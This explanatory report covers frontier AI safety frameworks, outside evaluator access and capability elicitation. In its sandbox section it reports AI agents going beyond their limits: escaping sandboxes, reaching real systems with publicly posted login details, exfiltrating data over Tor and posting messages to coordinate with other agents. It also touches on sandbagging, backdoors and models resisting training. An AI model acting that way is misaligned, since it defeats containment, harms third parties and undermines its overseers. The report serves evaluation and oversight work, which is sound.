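OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its High level. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* sets out how the requirements vary by subject. High ability in biology, cyber or AI research calls for security controls, but only biology and cyber also call for protection against misuse if OpenAI releases the model externally.

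The same analysis noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. The company therefore had to work out much of its response when a model approached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that preliminary evidence about Astra had made work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent at every stage of training.

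Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a critical level. For biological and cyber misuse, it requires safeguards on use only before outside release. For AI research, it also requires them before high-risk internal use. Google could therefore run a model with dangerous cyber abilities internally without the safeguards that would apply to its customers, although it would still have to secure the model's weights. OpenAI's rule for Critical models covers such internal use.

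For each capability threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. For the basic weapons threshold, it plans to keep filters that block dangerous exchanges, vet users who want exemptions, pay outsiders to find ways around the filters, and protect the model's weights. For novel weapons, it plans to extend these protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats. Its plan for automated AI research includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. The industry-wide measures are stricter and include security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to taking these measures on its own.

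### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the capability levels in its Preparedness Framework to High and Critical and removed persuasion, which it would handle through other policies. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also listed autonomous replication, sandbagging, and nuclear and radiological risks among the areas where OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests.

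On persuasion, Google DeepMind took the opposite approach and added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). At the same time, it extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. Version 3.1 of the framework added "Tracked Capability Levels", which catch less extreme risks earlier, for AI research, misalignment, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for cyber.

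Anthropic has changed its thresholds the most. In March 2025 it split its AI research threshold in two and added one for helping moderately resourced states with weapons programmes. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy, and it has since revised the AI research threshold twice and the novel weapons threshold once. The July 2026 revision settled whether the AI research threshold would be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors kept overall progress steady or slowing, a case that had come up in discussion. Anthropic decided it would not. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that it has found this hard to define.

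The European Union has begun to shape what a framework must contain. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Code calls for measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each serious risk, based on model capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Developers may add estimates of risk or measures of propensity. They must also explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. Signatories must cover cyber offence, which is one of the risks listed in the Code. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but the company says it will deal with legal requirements beyond that policy in separate documents.

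### Leaving room between tests

Developers set an early-warning level below the threshold because months may pass between full assessments, and models improve in the meantime. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a score of 80 per cent on some test counts as dangerous, that scores rise by 10 points a month, and that the developer tests every three months. A model could gain 30 points between tests, so the warning level has to be 50 per cent or lower. If progress sped up to 15 points a month, a model that had scored just under 50 per cent could pass 80 before the next test. The developer would then have to lower the warning level to 35 per cent or test every two months.

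Google DeepMind calls its warning levels "alert thresholds" and designs them to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. It may lower them or test more often if progress makes the buffer below the critical level too small. It may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if further analysis shows that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Updating is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means that reaching a threshold starts an internal discussion and does not automatically lead to new safeguards.

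Anthropic's 2023 policy set its buffer at sixfold growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, and required a test each time that measure grew fourfold. A year later Anthropic admitted that its tests in one subject had not been designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It replaced the number with a general requirement to show that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling out that the model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

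Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting before they are sure that a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. This gave OpenAI about a month to strengthen its precautions before it concluded that the model met the threshold. That is useful, but much less warning than a sixfold buffer was supposed to give.

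Anthropic's threshold for AI research counts as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. Expected doublings count because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared the threshold met in November 2026 on the basis of expected future models. Zinner notes a drawback of this approach: outsiders cannot check a forecast without the company's private evidence.

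### Can an outsider tell when a company has crossed its own line?

Terms like "significantly help", "substantially accelerating" and "severe scale" leave a lot to the company's judgement. Stelling and colleagues measured how far this problem extends by grading twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. For each company, they published a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

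Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The study also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
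| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk threshold. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories. Many also qualified major steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so outsiders could not predict what the company would do or show afterwards that it had broken a commitment.

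These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The study also graded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Its criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and others, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with that proposal about what a framework should contain. The 54 per cent figure is harder to dismiss, because a company could score three times the median using only commitments that its competitors have already made. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study, so its score no longer describes the version in force.

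The companies say more precise rules would soon be wrong. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024 because fixed tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It now says it cannot specify in highly specific detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. Google DeepMind similarly argues that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing and will often involve subjective analysis.

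This is a good argument for changing the tests but a weaker one for leaving the risk threshold blank, since a company can state how much harm it is willing to risk without knowing which test it will use next year. An outside evaluator needs the company to fix and publish a maximum risk, an indicator, or both. Without either, the evaluator can report what the model did but has little basis for disputing the company's view of what that means.

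### Who may move the line?

The companies also write and revise their own thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with one that depends on what competitors do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. He credited the company with announcing the change openly and in advance.

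Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic had defended the rewrite on the day it appeared, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. Both accounts can be true. If a company can withdraw a commitment when it becomes burdensome, outsiders should treat the commitment as a statement of current intentions.

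Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April and July 2026 and still declared it met in November, so revising a threshold does not always let a company escape it. Anthropic also publishes a list of changes with reasons, which Stelling and colleagues consider necessary for telling honest adaptation from weakening. The more serious loss is that reaching a threshold now has weaker consequences. The 2023 policy required a pause if a model reached a new level without adequate safeguards, whereas the present policy mostly calls for more security work, monitoring and reporting.

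Google DeepMind's revisions have mainly added to its framework without giving outsiders more say. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new version an improvement overall, especially for its tracked levels and stronger security. It also found the new governance section thin and accountability to outsiders limited.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

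Under all three frameworks, the safeguards a company requires can depend on what its competitors do. Google DeepMind reasons that if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. It says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still protect its own model better than the competitor did.

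Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry. Ten releases that each raise the total risk by 10 per cent multiply it by about 2.6, though none looks much worse than the one before. The fixed baselines in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological thresholds prevent this drift in judging what a model can do, but not in deciding which safeguards are enough.

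Anthropic argues in its defence that a careful company acting alone may not make the world safer. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and would release similar models anyway. It is also convenient for any company that wants to continue, because each can say the same about its rivals.

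Anthropic has put some limits on its own use of the argument. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. If comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether either condition holds.

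## What access does an outside evaluator need, and what are the risks?

An outside evaluator needs independent evidence to dispute a company's view of its own model, and the quality of that evidence depends on what the company lets the evaluator see and do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. More of each reduces both false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, where the evaluator overstates an ability. A false negative could lead a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

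### What each depth of access allows

Evaluators classify access to a model by how much of its internals they can inspect and change. In the table, grey-box access includes everything in the black-box row, and white-box access includes both.

| Depth of access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public product, with its refusals, filters and usage limits. |
| Black-box | Send prompts to the unreleased model and read its answers. The developer may add a helpful-only version, versions saved during training, the raw chain of thought and a way to switch off filters. |
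| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model on chosen data, change how it selects its words, and read the probabilities behind its answers, some of its internal signals and the responses of its filters. |
| White-box | Read and alter all the model's internal signals, fine-tune it towards any goal the evaluator can define mathematically, and examine the filters separately from the model. |

Tests of a model's public version don't show the most the model can do. Suppose a model could complete 80 per cent of a set of hazardous biology tasks, but its refusals and filters stop nine attempts in ten. An evaluator testing the public version would record a score of 8 per cent, while an attacker who got past the safeguards would have a model that scores 80 per cent. Usage limits may also prevent the evaluator from running enough attempts for a reliable result.

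Black-box access to a helpful-only model with the filters off removes most of this problem. The raw chain of thought can then help the evaluator tell whether the model is unable to do a task, refusing to do it, or failing on purpose. But the evaluator still has to find the right prompts, and can try only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

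With grey-box access, evaluators can train the model on the task, which Charnock and colleagues expect to give a more reliable upper limit on its abilities. Supervised fine-tuning, the method Hubinger trusted most, requires this access.

Grey-box access also makes some measurements more precise. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and log-probabilities show how likely it was to choose each one. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 multiple-choice questions, and the model has a 60 per cent chance of answering each correctly. If it answers each question once, chance gives the score a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. To reduce that to 1 point, the evaluator would have to ask every question 24 times. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 60 per cent directly, which removes this source of error. Log-probabilities help less when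 the model reasons at length before answering, and less still on agent tasks, where many sequences of steps could lead to success.

White-box access lets evaluators search inside the model for abilities that prompts do not bring out. Gradients show how a small change to any of the model's internal numbers would alter its output, so an evaluator can calculate which changes might release a suppressed ability. Evaluators can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to look for signs of sandbagging. These methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed in models with public weights. It is reasonable to expect white-box access to help with closed models too, but this is an extrapolation, because as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on one.

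Labels for types of access are not yet standard. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, count training data and development documents as part of white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues treat them separately. A company that promises "white-box access" therefore has to say whether it includes these materials.

### What the developer can tell the evaluator

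Charnock and colleagues identify four kinds of useful information, each of which helps an evaluator in a different way:

- Training data: If evaluators know which dangerous subjects the developer removed or kept, they can better predict what the model has learned and design tests for it.
- Deployment settings: These include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the tools it can use. An evaluator who has not seen the system prompt may mistake obedience to an instruction for a lack of ability.
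- The developer's own test results: If the company got a much higher score on a similar task, the outsider's method was probably too weak.
- Safeguards: Evaluators who know how the filters work can aim at their likely weaknesses.

A developer can share each kind of information in more or less detail. For its own tests, it might give only yes-or-no statements about the results, describe its methods and sample sizes, or share full reports and transcripts. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI said that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. OpenAI also completed a written "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading.

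A checklist takes the developer little effort and reveals few secrets, but the evaluator has to trust the answers. Full transcripts would let an evaluator check whether a low score reflected the model's limits or a poor test. In January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have given outsiders more than basic facts about its training data. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside groups, which may cover training data, could go considerably further.

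### How long an evaluation takes

Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. With one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and try basic prompts, but they usually cannot design new tests, build better tools for the model or repeat a run that went wrong. They may then mistake a fault in their own software for a limit of the model. More time also reduces false positives, because evaluators can repeat a surprising success and check how the model achieved it.

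The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Some engagements in 2026 were shorter. SecureBio had one week with early versions of GPT-5.5 in April, and METR's red-teamer spent three weeks (about 15 working days) inside Anthropic. The number of days is a crude measure, since what an evaluator can do also depends on how many people it has. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing, so that more days mean more hours of expert work.

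Longer tests may delay a release and take up the developer's staff time. The model may also change during those 20 days, so that the evaluator tests a different version from the one the company releases, as ARC did with GPT-4.

More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator with log-probabilities needs fewer repeated runs, and one with good documentation can work out faster how a model is set up. But a thousand pages of documents are of little use to an evaluator who has only three days, and an evaluator who can only send prompts can't reliably find a backdoor, however much documentation they have.

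Evaluators outside the developer's country can also lose access for political reasons. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* described reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. AISI said in a letter published in September 2026 that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. The following month, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

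### From "appropriate" access to three levels

The Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. The Code does not say what each would involve in practice, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought and control of the filters | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and filter responses | Adds full access to internal signals and filters, and fine-tuning towards any chosen goal |
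| Information | Outline of training topics, system prompt, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds the methods behind internal tests, and more detail on settings and tools | Adds the detailed make-up of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |
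| Proposed match in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The researchers matched the access levels to the Code based on their own reading of it. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, and that "best practice" or even "state of the art" access may not be enough to comply with it. They also had to infer current practice from public documents, so companies may have given some evaluators more access than the levels assume.

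Some evaluators have received less access than even AL1 requires. METR's model access for GPT-5.6 Sol resembled AL1, since it included a version without guardrails and the raw chain of thought. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had much less time than AL1 requires.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach". Companies have already offered many of its elements, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown AISI and CAISI how their safeguards are built and how their filters score particular prompts. This is good evidence that each element is technically possible, but weaker evidence that a company could supply them all together for an unreleased model in the weeks before launch.

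The AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for any outside evaluation. Evaluators must have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. A study of what ordinary users can get from a product might therefore need little more than the product, while an evaluator measuring the model's maximum capabilities would need a version that does not refuse requests. The standard also recommends that developers share system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, and that evaluators be able to fine-tune the model if customers can. But AEF-1 does not specify what kind of access is enough for each test, so evaluators and developers still have to negotiate it.

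### What developers fear, and the proposed answers

A frontier model's weights are among its developer's most valuable property, and someone who stole them could run the model without any safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators could work out parts of a model's design from the data they receive. For example, log-probabilities can reveal the width of the network, which the company may want to keep secret. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 5,000 numbers, the scores can vary in only 5,000 independent ways, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects the full set of scores for enough prompts can count those ways to find the network's width.

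Evaluators could also leak methods of getting past the safeguards, misuse a helpful-only model themselves, or carry know-how from one company to a competitor. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised login credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

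Their paper, published by the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, rates these risks for six types of access. The ratings come largely from workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists, so they reflect these experts' concerns more than how often such problems occur.

The most practical way to provide access is through a controlled interface. The evaluator requests a fine-tuning run or a reading of the model's internal activity, and the developer's computers carry it out. The weights never leave the company, which makes them much harder to copy, although an evaluator could still draw conclusions from the results. For more sensitive material, developers can invite evaluators to work on site, with screened staff, escorts and document rooms.

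Secure enclaves are sealed areas of a computer where a test can run on a model without exposing the model to the evaluator. They could eventually make deep access safer, but Charnock and colleagues say they must first become easier to operate and more efficient at large computations. Existing enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

Other measures limit the damage any one person could do. Under separation of duties, for instance, the person who studies the filters might have no access to the helpful-only model. Accounts can expire when an engagement ends, and logs can record which files each evaluator opened. Other industries routinely use such controls.

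They all take staff time, which is the developers' remaining concern. A single liaison officer and standard terms such as AEF-1 would reduce the work of negotiating and supervising each engagement. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. This shows that companies find some access worthwhile, but not that they would gain from giving more.

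### When the test itself is dangerous

Evaluators trying to find the most a model can do run it with safeguards off and give it tasks that favour persistence and finding ways around obstacles. They may also run the same test thousands of times. If a model goes beyond its task in one run out of a thousand, an evaluator who does 5,000 runs should expect about five such cases.

The usual protection is a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring a model. A sandbox can leak information even if the model never breaks out. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox had named the institute, identified a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

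Several sandboxes failed to contain models in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models exploited an unknown flaw to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also mentions a model that strayed to a site with a name similar to its target's and found publicly posted login details.

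In the AISI incident, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access because real attackers have it and the agents needed to download tools. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI discovered them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. One agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts and files. Internet access can therefore also make the measurements less reliable, because evaluators normally treat separate runs as independent.

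Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after these incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them, and it asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.
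- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it.
- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A false claim that there is no connection may lead the model to doubt that the systems it finds are real.
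- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

In August, OpenAI announced a review of its terms for outside testing. The review covers internet access, reduced safeguards, how credentials are handled and the conditions for stopping a test.

These precautions can make a test less realistic. Without internet access, a model cannot look up a newly published software flaw or download an unfamiliar tool, but a criminal could give the same model that access. Evaluators who cut the connection should therefore either expect to miss some dangerous capabilities or supply the likely tools inside the sandbox. The precautions also give developers more control over how outsiders test their models. That seems justified for containment, since a failure could harm people who had no part in the test, but it would be harder to defend if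 a company used the same terms to restrict what evaluators could look for.

Test results need protection too. Transcripts may contain details about dangerous pathogens or show how to get past a company's safeguards, and a cyber test may produce a working attack on software that people still use. An evaluator that stores such material becomes a target for the attackers it studies. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers redact sensitive details not central to a result and share the most hazardous reports only with evaluators with strong security.

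In August, AISI said it was building finer network controls for its cyber ranges to restrict connections while keeping the tests realistic. It already used such controls in its other evaluations. It also planned to require a specific justification for internet access, introduce monitoring that could block actions as they happened, and check that each task was solvable by the intended route. It was searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. The security expert Bruce Schneier called AISI's lessons for the future "good" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 1 October 2026, AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, an update on the security changes it had made, and said that work remained.

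## How does an evaluator find the most a model can do?

A model's performance in a test depends partly on whether the sandbox has internet access, how the instructions are worded, which tools the model has and when the evaluator stops the run. A model that fails under one set of conditions might succeed under another, so a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. Evaluators therefore treat a raw score as a lower limit on ability, although cheating or leaked answers can push the score above what the model can really do.

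The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and the best it could attain, which nobody can observe directly. If better tools raise a model's score from 20 to 45 per cent, the evaluator learns that the original gap was at least 25 percentage points, but not how much of it remains. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim as "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out the elicitation.

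METR (2024) drew up guidelines, which it described as informed guesses, for closing the gap between a model's test results and its full ability. Evaluators read the failed runs to find out why each one failed. Some failures have little to do with ability, such as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unused. METR calls these failures "spurious" and lets the evaluator either fix the fault and rerun the task or count the run as a success. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator should try to improve the model's performance on practice tasks, but count any such failure in the final test as a real one.

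### From better instructions to further training

The easiest step is to write clearer instructions. A prompt can tell the model to plan before acting, split the task into parts, or keep going without waiting for a human's approval. This shows whether the model failed only because it misunderstood what the evaluator wanted. It takes mainly staff time, and evaluators can have another model suggest the new wording. However, a prompt tuned for one model may make another perform worse, and a hint can give away part of the solution. METR would let evaluators put general facts in every prompt, such as the date or how the tools work. If the model needs a hint specific to one task, METR counts that as a real failure.

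A harness, the tools and agent software around a model, lets the model act on its plans and see the results. With a command line, for example, it can run code and correct its own errors. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier steps of a long run with a summary. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges with compaction than without. Good harnesses take skilled engineers time to build. A faulty one can make a model look weak, for example when a browsing tool fails to display the part of a page that the task depends on. A harness built closely around the test tasks can raise the score without helping on other tasks.

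With more working time and tokens, a model can explore, recover from mistakes and check its work. This reveals tasks it can do only slowly. But the evaluator pays for every extra token, and some are wasted. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 AISI study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, found that on a set of medical questions models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The researchers credited each run with its best answer, so a user who could not tell which answer was best would get less from the model than the score suggests.

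Evaluators can also run the same task many times and keep the best result. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the main statistic in AISI's pre-release tests is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. But repetition adds nothing if an average score of 5 per cent means that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest.

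Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which one succeeded. METR (2026) cites AlphaCode, a model that writes programs. It solved close to none of its problems with one try, more than 15 per cent with 1,000 tries and more than 30 per cent with a million, on tasks where running the program shows whether it works. Without an automatic check, common ways of choosing among answers, such as a majority vote, stop helping after several hundred attempts. McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of such checks on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Letting models submit repeatedly added 25 percentage points to their scores when they learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. Someone attacking a computer network gets that kind of feedback from the target, but someone with a hundred suggested laboratory procedures may have to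 spend weeks testing each one. A high pass@100 (the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds) would therefore overstate the danger in the laboratory case.

Expert help shows what a skilled person can achieve with the model, and where the model gets stuck on its own. A specialist can choose a promising approach, spot an error, or repair a failed step by hand and let the model continue. This takes up the time of specialists, who are hard to find. The results are misleading when the specialist does the hard part, so a fair test also needs a comparison with similar specialists working without the model. Even then, the result is weak evidence of what novices could do, because they might not notice the errors that the specialist corrected.

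The most demanding method is to train the model further on tasks like those in the test. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) explains that if a dangerous ability fails to appear even after reinforcement learning, the developer can make a stronger safety case than prompting would support. Further training matters most for models with public weights, because attackers can train those too. It requires deeper access to the model, computing power, and either good examples or a reliable way to score attempts. A model that saw the test answers during training will score too high. Extensive training may also teach the model something new, and the result then reflects what an attacker could build from the model more than what the model could already do. A model might also resist the training, as Hubinger and Redwood Research discussed.

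### AISI's experiments with larger budgets

Tokens are the easiest of these inputs to vary, and AISI has studied them most closely. In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular. Each organisation tested older models and models released in November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks, with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Both used compaction or a similar method.

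The recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved, but by less. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size took more tokens than the last. If a doubling added 3 points (an invented figure), going from 10 million to 50 million tokens would add about 7 points, and adding another 7 would require a budget of 250 million.

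A single run at 50 million tokens still cost only about $10 on average and under $60 at most, though a few of Irregular's hardest tasks cost almost $100 per run. Evaluations become expensive because they involve running many tasks several times each. AISI and Irregular acknowledged that they had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that they could not fully separate the harness's effect from the model's.

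They had also tested only cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues extended the work to mathematics, software, medicine and general expert knowledge. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple harness and ran each task ten times, five with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five without. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended if the model kept repeating itself. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the range normally used in published tests.

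| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

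The mathematics figure comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models. Gains on the two software tests were small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's July 2026 summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, starts from a smaller budget and reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on the same two tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, where the usual budget is tiny, a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit.

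McFadyen and colleagues also included earlier AISI results on two sets of cyber tasks. All ten models tested on short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at a low level and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. An evaluator therefore can't interpret a flat curve without looking at how high it is. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau as budgets increased, and OpenAI cites a gain of up to 59 per cent in AISI's cyber-range tests when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

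How the evaluator spends the budget also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs using the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 per cent, but on FrontierMath only from 63 to 65 per cent, and three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split. An evaluator who divides a fixed budget in the way that worked for older models may therefore underestimate what newer ones can do.

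### Why a cap distorts both the level and the trend

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the human working time for 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each one. An agent needs roughly thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week of work. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that determine a model's time horizon. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

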